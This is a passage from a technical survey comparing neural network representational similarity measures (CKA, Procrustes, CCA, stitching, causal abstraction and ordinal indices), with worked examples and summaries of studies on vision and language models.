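A small Procrustes distance implies a small decoder distance, because the right-hand side is at most 2P². The reverse holds only if R is small. For example, when D is 0.1, P must lie between 0.07 and 0.38 if R is 2, but between 0.52 and 1 if R is 100. The maximum value of P is about 1.41. Two representations that differ a little in very many directions can therefore support almost the same average decoder and still be far apart under Procrustes.

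The two distances can rank pairs of networks in different orders even when R is at its smallest. In the four-input example, with the kind of penalty CKA uses, doubling the second neuron gives D = 0.42 and P = 0.32, while deleting it gives D = 0.28 and P = 0.46. R is 2 in both cases. The decoder distance thus ranks the two changes in the same order as CKA.

The bounds apply to the normalized representations. For CKA's penalty, these are rescaled copies of the originals, so P is the scaled Procrustes distance. For the penalties of CCA and GULP, normalization fully or partly whitens the representations, so the bounds do not apply to the Procrustes distance between the original activations.

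### Usable information

Later layers are rarely linear regressions. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, allow any family V of predictors, such as linear classifiers or networks of a given size. Let H_V(Y | Z) be the lowest average cross-entropy loss that a predictor in V can reach when it predicts the label Y from the representation Z. The usable information is the reduction in loss that Z makes possible,

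I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z),

where ∅ stands for a predictor that sees no input. For the four inputs of the XOR task, the usable information about the answer is zero if V contains only linear classifiers and one bit if V also contains small ReLU networks. The inputs are the same in both cases, and ordinary mutual information, which allows any predictor, is one bit.

Almudévar and Ortega score the similarity of two representations by how much of one's variance a map from a chosen family can reconstruct from the other, and take the lower of the two directions. Enlarging the family never lowers the score, because the best map from the smaller family is still available. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks, affine maps always gave the highest scores, followed by orthogonal maps with scaling and then orthogonal maps alone. In fully connected networks, CKA closely tracked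 the score for orthogonal maps with scaling (R² = 0.94), while SVCCA tracked it less closely (R² = 0.65). This link between CKA and usable information is an empirical correlation, whereas CKA's link to linear decoders is a mathematical identity.

Stitching fits into the same scheme. Keep the second network's later layers fixed, and let V contain those layers alone and in combination with every allowed stitching map. The usable information that the second representation Z₂ adds to the first, Z₁, is then

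I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max(0, L₁₂ − L₂),

where L₂ is the second network's own loss and L₁₂ is the lowest loss after stitching Z₁ into its later layers. The equation follows almost directly from the way Almudévar and Ortega define V. It clarifies what the stitching penalty measures, but it gives no new reason to trust the result of a stitching experiment.

### Why stitching needs both directions

A layer's input always stitches perfectly into the layer's output, because the layer itself is a suitable map. The reverse can fail if the layer has discarded information that the task needs. A successful stitch in one direction therefore shows only that the source contains the information the receiving layers need. Almudévar and Ortega trained maps in both directions for every pair and found a large gap between the two scores for many of them. They propose using the lower score.

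Stitching can succeed in both directions even when two representations contain different information about the labels. Two classifiers might each misclassify a different 10% of the images. Each network's later layers can reach 90% accuracy using the other's features, so stitching loses no accuracy in either direction. But each network gets images right that the other gets wrong, so a combination could do better than either. The proofs by Almudévar and Ortega treat equal average loss as equal information, which this case contradicts.

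A high stitching score can also come from the trained map rather than from similarity between the representations. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that when layers of one ResNet-18 were stitched into other layers of the same network, some very distant layers scored as high as a layer stitched into itself. The map, trained on the task loss, may have learned to produce unusual activations that the receiving layers happen to classify correctly. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* reports successful stitches into image classifiers from networks trained on other tasks and other kinds of data, and even from clustered random noise. If the noise clusters correspond to the labels, the map only has to send each cluster to activations that the later layers assign to the right class. The noise then contains usable information about the label, but this makes it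 similar to a trained network only in a very limited sense.

### From fine tasks to coarse ones

Two representations that are similar for a detailed task are also similar for simpler versions of it. Suppose two representations contain the same information about an animal's breed, meaning that neither adds any to the other. If breed determines species, neither adds information about species either. Almudévar and Ortega prove this in general for a task Y and a coarser task g(Y). If predictors are restricted to a family V, the result also requires that applying g to the output of any predictor in V gives another predictor in V.

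The limiting case is reconstructing the whole input. Representations that are equivalent for this task are equivalent for every task that is a function of the input. Equivalence for a single task does not imply equivalence for reconstruction, since two networks can agree about species after discarding different details about breed.

The theorem requires the condition about added information, which matching losses alone do not establish, but the pattern held in experiments anyway. Almudévar and Ortega took networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, stitched them for that task, then tested the same representations on the dataset's 20 broader classes. In nearly all pairs, similarity was at least as high on the broader classes as on the original 100, and they attribute the rare exceptions to imperfect training of the stitching maps. All comparisons were between image classifiers of the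 same general type, none of them transformers.

### Decodable information that the network does not use

All these measures describe what a decoder could extract, but the network's own later layers may not use that information. For example, a decoder can read a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, even though that neuron has no effect on later layers.

Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, ablated (switched off) groups of units and tested whether similarity measures follow the resulting change in the network's performance or the change in what a linear decoder can extract. Every measure was more sensitive to decodability. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than regularized forms of CCA, but their advantage shrank when the standard was the network's performance. These results would be expected if the measures are averages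 over hypothetical decoders.

The gap between what a linear decoder can read and what the model uses also appears within single models. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count up to ten objects. They fitted a linear decoder of the count to the activations of each token, which corresponds to one image patch. They also tested whether the model's answer changed when they replaced a token's activations with those from an image with a different count. In the final layers, the decoders read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those tokens' activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the decoders did poorly, but replacing an object token's activations could change the answer.

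Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found only partial overlap between the features a linear decoder picks out and those that affect a model's answer. Their decoder predicted whether a language model with 9 billion parameters would answer "True" or "False". The features were directions from a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Of the 100 features most aligned with the decoder, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Chance would give fewer than one, so the decoder did pick out some features that the model uses. Averaged over five repetitions, removing 23 features that were high on both lists changed 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for features high only on the decoder's list and 1.0% for random ones. The 10.5% is unsurprising because one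 of the lists was chosen for its effect on the answer. The low overlap and the modest effect of the decoder's own features are more informative.

### Same decoding, different neurons

Two networks can also support the same decoders when their neurons specialize in different ways. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, with and without an added objective that pushed neurons to specialize in single digits. Over 20 random seeds, mean CKA with a reference network was 0.976 in both cases, and the Procrustes score fell only from 0.950 to 0.941 with the added objective. The score on a measure that compares how neurons' response profiles are arranged relative to each other fell from 0.958 to 0.502.

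Rotation-invariant measures discard the tuning of neurons by design, so this result demonstrates a known property, not a defect in the formulas. How much the result matters depends on whether the difference in tuning has consequences. The specialized networks were less accurate on strongly blurred digits (28% against 32%), but the difference was not statistically significant at any single level of strong blur. The added objective also changed the connections between neurons, so tuning may not be the cause of the lower accuracy.

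Bertram and colleagues also found that in recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons had close to the maximum similarity with the full population. A high score therefore doesn't show what the other 95% are doing.

### What a readout-based claim can assert

A score of this kind supports the claim that decoders from a stated family, fitted on the stated inputs, would make similar predictions from both representations, on average over the stated targets. Someone who plans to fit such decoders, as in transfer learning, needs to know this. Researchers can also use this claim to justify an invariance without appealing to the architecture or a special basis. A researcher who argues for CKA in this way has to justify penalizing large decoder weights, while one who argues for CCA has to justify not penalizing them.

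A failure to decode a property can be stronger evidence about the network's own computation than a success. If no predictor in a family can extract a property, no later layer in that family can use it. But the family has to include the computation the network performs next. Huang and Chang decoded one token at a time, while attention combines many tokens. This may be why middle-layer tokens affected the answer even though the decoders extracted little from them.

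To claim that two networks use the same information, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the output, or build the measure from the networks' actual readouts. Yao and colleagues take the second approach with their distance between attention keys, which averages over the queries the model produces. A difference between keys that has no effect under any of those queries doesn't count toward the distance, even if a fitted decoder could easily read it.

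## Should directions with little variance count?

Two measures can be invariant to the same transformations and still give different weight to other changes. CKA and the Procrustes distance are both invariant to rotation and overall scaling, yet in the four-input example they ranked deleting and doubling a neuron in opposite orders, because they weight each direction of activation space by a different function of its variance.

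### How each measure weights a direction

Principal component analysis splits a centered activation matrix X into perpendicular directions, ordered by variance. Each direction has a response profile over the inputs, and the profiles of different directions are uncorrelated. Let uᵢ be the i-th profile, scaled to unit length, and sᵢ its variance. Up to a constant that cancels below, the Gram matrix is then

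XXᵀ = Σ sᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ.

Suppose a second network Y has the same profiles but different variances tᵢ. CKA is the cosine between the two Gram matrices, so

CKA = Σ sᵢtᵢ / √(Σ sᵢ² · Σ tᵢ²).

For matrices scaled to norm 1, the squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2S. The similarity S is the sum of the singular values of YᵀX, which here are proportional to √(sᵢtᵢ):

S = Σ √(sᵢtᵢ) / √(Σ sᵢ · Σ tᵢ).

CKA weights a direction by the product of its variances in the two representations, and Procrustes by the product of its standard deviations. CCA first rescales every direction to the same variance, so all directions count equally.

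The profiles of real networks only partly match. In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) write both CKA and CCA as sums over all pairs of profiles, one from each network. In CCA, each pair contributes its squared inner product, and CKA also multiplies this by the two variances.

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) show analytically that replacing a single component k with noise of equal variance lowers CKA by about sₖ²/Σsᵢ² and S by about sₖ/Σsᵢ. They confirm both formulas on five sets of recordings from monkeys.

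### One large direction and fifty small ones

Suppose two networks share one direction of variance 100, and each has 50 other directions of variance 1 that are uncorrelated with the other network's. Only the shared direction contributes to the numerators, so CKA is 100²/(100² + 50), S is 100/150, and the mean squared CCA correlation is 1/51. The second row below shows the reverse case, where the networks share the 50 low-variance directions but not the high-variance one.

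| Shared directions | CKA | Procrustes similarity S | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large one | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| The 50 small ones | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The low-variance directions together account for a third of each network's variance. Procrustes gives them a third of the weight, CKA gives them 0.5%, and CCA gives them 98%.

Some studies report the Procrustes result as an angle, rescaled to the score 1 − (2/π)arccos S. This score changes steeply near S = 1, which makes small differences easier to see. If noise replaces one of the 50 small directions in a copy of a network, CKA is 0.9999 and S is 0.993, but the angular score is 0.93. The angular score still ranks pairs of networks in the same order as S.

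### Noise and the cost of reading

Noise can swamp directions with little variance, which is one reason to discount them. This matters most for brain recordings, because neuroscientists can record only a small part of a population. Kang and colleagues set aside trial-to-trial noise, which averaging reduces, and study the error from recording too few neurons. In a simple case, one direction has a larger variance than the others, which all have the same variance. If the larger variance exceeds a threshold that depends on the ratio of inputs to recorded neurons, the estimated direction lies close to the true one. Below the threshold, the estimate is spread over the other directions and is hardly better than a random guess.

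As a result, CKA and CCA both underestimate the similarity of the full populations. Kang and colleagues propose a correction, but it reliably recovers only the leading directions. This problem doesn't arise in artificial networks, where a researcher can record every neuron and repeat the measurement exactly.

A linear readout also needs larger weights to use small directions. To produce a signal of variance 1 from a direction of variance s, it needs a squared weight of 1/s, so in the example above a small direction needs 100 times the squared weight of the large one. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, but a network can still learn them if they improve its performance on the task.

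A third reason to discount low-variance directions is that they may be less reproducible. Kornblith and colleagues found that the highest-variance directions are similar in networks trained from different seeds. If the low-variance directions differ at random, a measure that weights all directions equally will mostly reflect those differences. Ding and colleagues suspect that this is why CCA-based measures rate two layers of one network as more similar than the same layer in two networks.

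### Variance depends on the inputs

A direction's variance depends on which inputs the researcher shows the network. Suppose a direction is active for images with a traffic light and inactive for all others. If a share p of the images contain one, the direction's variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them do and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. The direction's weight in the numerator of CKA differs by a factor of more than 600 between these two sets of images, although the network is the same.

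Adding inputs does not solve this problem if the mix of inputs stays the same. In a study of speech models, Khaous and Wisniewski found that increasing the number of vowel categories from five to 28 changed the gap between two representations by 0.005, far less than swapping some categories for others did.

Later layers can also amplify a low-variance direction. If one direction has a tenth of another's standard deviation, an outgoing weight ten times as large gives both the same effect on the next layer. Whether trained networks rely on low-variance directions like this is an empirical question.

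### Removing the small components

Ding and colleagues tested how many principal components can be deleted from a representation before a similarity measure detects the change. They used the last layer of BERT, which has 768 neurons, and deleted the components with the lowest variance first. After each deletion, they trained a linear classifier on the reduced layer to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and measured the distance between the reduced layer and the original. A deletion counted as detectable once this distance exceeded the average distance between models trained from different seeds.

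| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier's accuracy was 80% on the full layer, and guessing would give 50%, so CKA missed a change that removed more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. PWCCA also rates models from different seeds as very dissimilar, which made its threshold demanding, but it was still the most sensitive measure.

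In a larger version of the test, Ding and colleagues used ten BERT models with 14 levels of deletion each, and correlated each measure's distances with the differences in accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. When the representations came from different layers instead, CKA had the highest correlation on the same classification task, at 0.91, followed by Procrustes at 0.89 and PWCCA at 0.83. Deleting the smallest components first favours a measure that gives them weight, so neither test alone can determine the right weighting.

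Both tests also rely on a newly fitted classifier, which may use information that the model itself does not. A third test used the models' own answers, comparing 100 copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to almost 60% on difficult sentence pairs unlike those in training. The rank correlation between these differences in accuracy and the distances between the copies' representations, computed on ordinary sentences, was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. The ordering was statistically significant in most layers. Some of what CKA discounts is therefore related to behaviour, though a correlation does not show that the small directions cause the differences.

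### Features that a network uses equally

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute two unrelated features of a list of 32 binary digits, each through a separate linear readout of the last hidden layer. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new inputs.

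The easy feature nevertheless accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard feature for about 5%. The first two principal components separated the inputs by the easy feature alone. If each feature had a single direction, CKA would weight the easy feature about 100 times as much as the hard one, and Procrustes about ten times as much, although the network uses both in the same way.

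Part of the gap arises because the network learns the easy feature first, and that feature's variance keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the rest to the many ways of computing a nonlinear feature. For example, a network can compute XOR through different intermediate steps, and no linear map turns the resulting patterns into one another. When the researchers counted the variance due to any pattern of the digits relevant to the hard feature, and also trained on that feature first, the gap disappeared. A feature's variance was also affected by other properties that do not change its role, such as how common it is in the training data.

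*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows the consequences for representational similarity analysis, which Kang and colleagues describe as equivalent to CKA once it includes a centering step. Networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features resembled networks trained on easy features more than they resembled each other, even though the easy-feature networks could not solve the hard tasks.

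These results are strong evidence against treating variance as a measure of importance, but they don't show that every low similarity score was wrong, because two networks that compute XOR through different intermediate steps do have different representations. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in variance reflect real differences in computation, but argue that they mislead researchers who use variance to infer which features a system uses. Weighting directions equally, as CCA does, would not fix the comparison between hard-feature networks, because CCA can only match patterns that are related by a linear map.

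### Small directions that recur

If directions with little variance were mostly random, they would not agree across individuals. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner tested this in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024), using fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. They computed the rotation that best aligned two people's responses to one set of images, then measured how much variance the two people shared along each direction on other images.

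People shared directions from the first to beyond the hundredth in rank. This limit came from having only 766 images that all participants had seen, and Gauthaman and colleagues expect more images to reveal more shared directions. Without a rotation fitted to each person, they could detect only about ten. Agreement between people declined somewhat at higher ranks, so the directions with less variance include more that is specific to one person.

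The shared variance fell with rank k roughly as k^(−1.5). If two representations have 700 identical directions whose variances follow this rule, the first ten receive these shares of the total weight:

| Measure | Weight of a direction | Share of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | k^(−3) | 99.6% |
| Procrustes | k^(−1.5) | 79% |
| CCA | equal | 1.4% |

This agrees with Gauthaman and colleagues' finding that a standard representational similarity analysis was sensitive to only a handful of directions. It also weakens the argument from reproducibility, since many of the directions that barely affect CKA are reproducible. The recordings can't show whether later brain areas use them.

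Evidence from artificial networks seems to point the other way. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) examined over 200,000 principal components from image networks with different seeds, architectures and training tasks. They measured how well a linear regression could predict each component from the activations of other networks. Most components were almost unpredictable, but a small subset recurred in nearly every network and also matched human brain responses. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared components hardly changed its similarity to the brain.

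That last result may reflect the similarity measure as much as the networks. If a standard measure depends on about ten directions, a network needs only about ten to keep its score. The finding that most components are specific to one network does not have this problem, because the regressions predicted each component separately. But Chen and Bonner ranked components by how widely they recur, not by variance, so a cutoff on variance would not necessarily keep the same ones. A recurring component also wasn't necessarily learned. Untrained networks shared some components because they processed the same images, and those components matched the brain much less well.

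### When a few coordinates dominate

In language models, the directions with the most variance are often the outlier dimensions that training with Adam produces. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with such large activations, one or two principal components hold 50% to 90% of the variance, while in the other models that share is spread over hundreds of components. The same CKA score can therefore summarize one or two directions for one pair of models and hundreds for another.

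Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, found a CKA of 0.99 between middle layers of two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The smaller model scored 24.5% on a math test and the larger scored 82.9%. CKA was high for almost any pairing of their middle layers, so it could not identify which layers corresponded. Yang and colleagues traced this to a few coordinates whose typical activations were about 50 times the median. When they removed the largest 1% of coordinates from each model, the best matches moved closer to layers at the same relative depth, and CKA between the last layers was only 0.38.

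The effect of outlier dimensions depends on the model and the quantity being measured. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compares the directions that represent negation in four languages. Outlier dimensions substantially inflated the cosine similarity between these directions in two Gemma models, but removing the largest dimension in Qwen and Llama models changed the average similarity by at most 0.002.

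Researchers have long proposed removing or rescaling the coordinates that dominate similarity scores. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five dimensions accounted for most of the variation in similarity between words, and that removing just one could completely change which words counted as similar. The models' behaviour depended less on these dimensions than the similarity scores did, so the paper recommends standardizing every coordinate before any comparison.

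However, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that outlier dimensions in the last layer help a model predict frequent words. A model that keeps only these dimensions predicts just a few very common words, and its predictions are occasionally correct.

Yang and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen3 model to match the larger one's activations at every layer, which lowered its accuracy in mathematics to 11.3%. When they left the largest coordinates out of the training objective, its final accuracy was even lower, at 5.6%. So a correction that makes a similarity score more informative does not necessarily make it a better training target. The result does not establish that the model needed those coordinates, because leaving them out also puts more weight on all the others.

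### Truncation

The simplest compromise is to drop the small directions and count the remaining ones equally. SVCCA sets the cutoff by the share of variance explained, while Kang and colleagues keep the top ten components. Truncation assumes that a boundary separates signal from noise and that the researcher knows where it is. In the example with one large shared direction, the mean squared correlation is 1 if we keep 65% of the variance, 0.17 if we keep 70%, and 0.02 if we keep 99%. When the variances follow a power law, as in visual cortex, they have no gap that would suggest a cutoff.

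One can also remove the directions with the most variance. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA. This assumes that the dominant coordinates are irrelevant to the question and that the neuron axes are meaningful. Standardizing each coordinate also assumes that the axes are meaningful. Neither step would remove the outlier after a rotation of the residual stream. Removing the leading principal components instead would preserve the invariance to rotation.

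### Partial whitening and ridge penalties

A ridge penalty λ reduces the effect of differences in variance without a cutoff. As in GULP, it weights each direction by s/(s + λ), where s is the variance along that direction. Directions with variance well above λ count almost equally, and those well below it count roughly in proportion to their variance.

As λ grows, the cosine that Harvey and colleagues compute between decoder predictions goes from CCA to CKA. The partial whitening of Williams and colleagues goes from CCA to Procrustes as λ = α/(1 − α) grows. The results for the example with one large shared direction are as follows.

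| λ | Cosine of decoder predictions | Similarity after partial whitening and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| very large | 0.995 | 0.67 |

Changing λ can produce almost any score, so the result means little unless something outside the comparison determines λ, such as a known noise level. A value of λ is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the activations. If we multiply all activations by ten and keep λ at 10, the cosine falls from 0.67 to 0.02. GULP avoids this problem by normalizing the total variance first.

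### Weighting by effect on the output

The remaining option is to weight each direction by its effect on the output. If the network's next step is linear and produces XW, a unit direction v with variance s contributes s‖Wᵀv‖² to the variance of the output. In the networks of Lampinen and colleagues, a feature with little variance in the hidden layer can affect the output as much as the easy feature does, and this weighting would then treat the two as equally important.

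A measure computed from XW also avoids a limit on measures that use activations alone, which must ignore either every unequal stretch or none. XW stays the same when W compensates for an invertible linear map of X, so the measure ignores all such reparameterizations but can still weight directions differently. The distance between attention keys that Yao and colleagues propose works this way.

For the last layer, however, this amounts to comparing outputs. For earlier layers, the effect of a direction generally differs between inputs, and the effect of a small change may not predict that of a large one. The researcher also has to decide which outputs matter. Harvey and colleagues make that choice explicit by averaging over a stated set of decoding targets. Ding and colleagues object to defining similarity through a few such tasks, because they may miss some differences between representations.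 They found that models whose representations supported a classifier equally well on familiar data often had very different accuracy on unfamiliar data. A direction with no effect on the chosen outputs can therefore still matter for other inputs or tasks.

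## Can nonlinear changes be ignored without making every pair of networks equivalent?

Apart from the transform that inverts a known activation function, the measures so far compare representations through linear maps. Linear maps can't bend activation space, so these measures can give low similarity to two networks that represent exactly the same variable. Suppose two networks represent an animal's heading θ with four neurons each. The first has activations (cos θ, sin θ, 2 cos 2θ, 2 sin 2θ), and the second has (cos θ, sin θ, 2 cos 3θ, 2 sin 3θ). In both networks, the activations form a closed loop with a different point for each heading. Yet for evenly spaced headings, linear CKA is 0.06 and the mean squared CCA correlation is 0.5.

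Curved representations also occur in real systems. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, cite recordings in which the joint activity of grid cells, which help animals navigate, lies on a doughnut-shaped surface. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite language models that arrange the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position in a sequence. A researcher may want to ignore the shape of such representations and compare only the variables they encode.

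### Some map always exists

If two networks each map n inputs to n distinct activation vectors, pairing the vectors input by input gives an invertible map from one representation to the other, and with two or more neurons this map can even be continuous. Saying that two representations are the same up to an invertible map therefore means only that both give different inputs different vectors. A trained image classifier and a copy with random weights usually both do this.

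Adding inputs solves the similar problem with invertible linear maps, but not when any invertible map is allowed. If networks F and G each give different inputs different activations, we can map F's representation to G's on every possible input by recovering the input from F's activations and then applying G. Almudévar and Ortega start from this unrestricted case, in which two representations are equivalent if they contain the same information about the input. An image's pixels and a network's last layer are then equivalent unless the network has discarded information about the image.

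If we could check every input instead of a finite sample, requiring continuity would limit which representations count as equivalent, because a continuous invertible map can't turn a loop into a line segment.

### Newman's objection

Philosophers faced the same problem in the 1920s. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing.

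Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group. The drawing is informative because we specified which relation the lines stand for. Russell, however, claimed only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure. Newman pointed out that any collection with the right number of members has such a relation, since we can list the pairs that it should connect. Russell's claim therefore implies only how many things the world contains. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, quote a letter in which Russell conceded that his statements were "either false or trivial".

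Excluding relations that are mere lists of pairs is not a sufficient defence. Newman considered four objects named a, α, β and γ, and a structure that connects a to each of the others. A list of three pairs produces this structure, but so does a relation that is not a mere list, "named by letters of different alphabets". The defender must therefore also separate important relations from trivial ones. Russell had no basis for doing this, because on his theory we know only which objects these relations connect. Demopoulos and Friedman describe how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to solve a similar problem by making the distinction a basic concept of logic, a solution they reject.

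*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) describes a second reading of Russell's claim, in which we know the structure of the relations between objects but not which relations they are. On that reading, our knowledge is far from trivial.

The claim that some invertible map relates two networks' representations is the kind of claim Newman objected to. CKA and the Procrustes distance avoid the objection because they compare specific relations between inputs, computed from the activations. Researchers are also in a better position than Russell because they can examine the map itself and rule out some kinds of map. But they need a reason for calling the remaining kinds important.

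### Any algorithm fits any network

One possible solution is to test what activations do, and not just what they contain. Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. An invertible alignment map turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, with a separate block for each variable in the algorithm. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces one block with its values from a second input, converts the result back into activations and lets the network finish. If the block holds the variable, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests that produce the predicted output.

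Researchers usually allow only orthogonal alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that meets five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Every layer keeps all inputs apart.
- At every layer, each possible output can result from some activations.
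- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. The spare neurons provide coordinates that preserve the values of earlier variables, so replacing a block loses no information. The third assumption ensures that the map can send each edited set of coordinates to activations that produce the required output. The theorem covers only interventions whose values come from actual inputs, which are the ones researchers use.

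Any two networks that meet the assumptions therefore both implement whichever algorithm for the task we choose. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) identifies a related gap. An invertible change of variables carries an abstraction over to the changed model, but linking each concept to its own block of coordinates requires more structure.

Sutter and colleagues also tested how easy such maps are to find. In one task, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether the first two were equal, whether the last two were equal, and whether those two answers agreed. With orthogonal maps, the accuracy for an algorithm that makes both comparisons separately fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two comparisons are easier to find in earlier layers. With a nonlinear map (a ten-layer reversible neural network), accuracy was nearly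 perfect in every layer of the small network. The most complex map they tried on the first layer exceeded 80% accuracy even when the small network had random weights.

The second task tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but nonlinear maps could still align them with an algorithm for solving it. Models with random weights could be aligned perfectly at every size.

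The results for models that can't do the task show that a trained alignment map can supply a computation the network lacks. This is more worrying in practice than the theorem, which doesn't cover these models because it assumes that the network solves the task. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find a suitable map. For an algorithm that stores the first of the four vectors, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small.

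### Implementation without explanation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem and keeps the permissive definition of implementation. Under an unrestricted map, the interventions control the output as the algorithm predicts, which is enough for implementation in a minimal sense. But the paper argues that not every such implementation explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations.

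For example, suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match in the same way that two faces do. If we explain this as a comparison of two relations, we expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. An alignment map that merely fits the original shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

The paper also treats the difficulty of finding these maps as a sign that they are contrived, and reports that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. This is true of the algorithm that stores the first vector, but Sutter and colleagues' reversible networks reached nearly perfect accuracy for the algorithms that compare vectors. The argument from generalization is stronger because it does not depend on the maps being hard to find.

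An unrestricted map also makes it hard to say that a network has misrepresented something. If the network treats two different faces as the same, we can always describe it as perfectly implementing an algorithm that makes the same mistake. To call the answer an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm without the mistake, even though it fits the network less well.

### Limiting complexity or distortion

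One remedy is to limit the complexity of the map, as usable information does by fixing a family of predictors. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer reversible network gave nearly perfect alignment throughout training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and orthogonal maps came close only in the fully trained model. Measuring the complexity needed for a good fit therefore detects a change that measuring only the best possible fit would miss. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy, and a limit of eight layers is too loose for the alignment test to distinguish the trained Pythia model from the same model with random weights.

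Another option is to ignore only nonlinear changes that distort distances by no more than a set limit. Let L be the largest factor by which a map multiplies the distance between any two points, divided by the smallest such factor. If L is 1, the map preserves distances up to one overall scale. Any invertible map between two finite sets of distinct points has a finite L, so calling two networks equivalent up to bounded distortion is informative only if the researcher states the limit.

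Suppose one network places inputs on a straight line at positions x from 0 to π, and another places them on a half-circle at (cos x, sin x). Close neighbours stay almost the same distance apart, but the distance between the two ends falls from π to 2, so L is about 1.57. The two representations are therefore equivalent if the limit on L is 2. But a linear decoder can read sin x, which measures closeness to the middle of the range, perfectly from the half-circle. If the inputs are evenly spaced, its best prediction of sin x from the line is the same for every input.

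Neither limit defines a transformation group, because combining two allowed maps can exceed the limit. Two maps that each have a distortion of 2 can have a distortion of 4 when combined, and combining two eight-layer maps makes a sixteen-layer map. Network A can therefore count as equivalent to B, and B to C, without A being equivalent to C. Reporting the complexity or distortion needed to map one network to another is safer than sorting networks into classes.

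### Preserving the order of distances

A researcher can avoid fitting a map by comparing only which inputs are closer together. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* does this with two indices. The triplet index is the share of comparisons of the form "A is closer to B than to C" that have the same result in both networks. The quadruplet index is the same share for comparisons of the form "A is closer to B than C is to D", with four different inputs.

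Both indices are invariant to translation, isotropic scaling, orthogonal maps and any nonlinear change that preserves the order of the distances. Unrelated representations have an expected score of ½ if ties are rare, regardless of the number of neurons or inputs. Arbitrarily changing 1% of a large set of inputs can move the triplet index by at most about 0.03. When there are no ties, a triplet index of 1 means that every input has the same k nearest neighbours in both networks, for every k. Researchers often cite agreement between nearest neighbours as evidence that different models converge.

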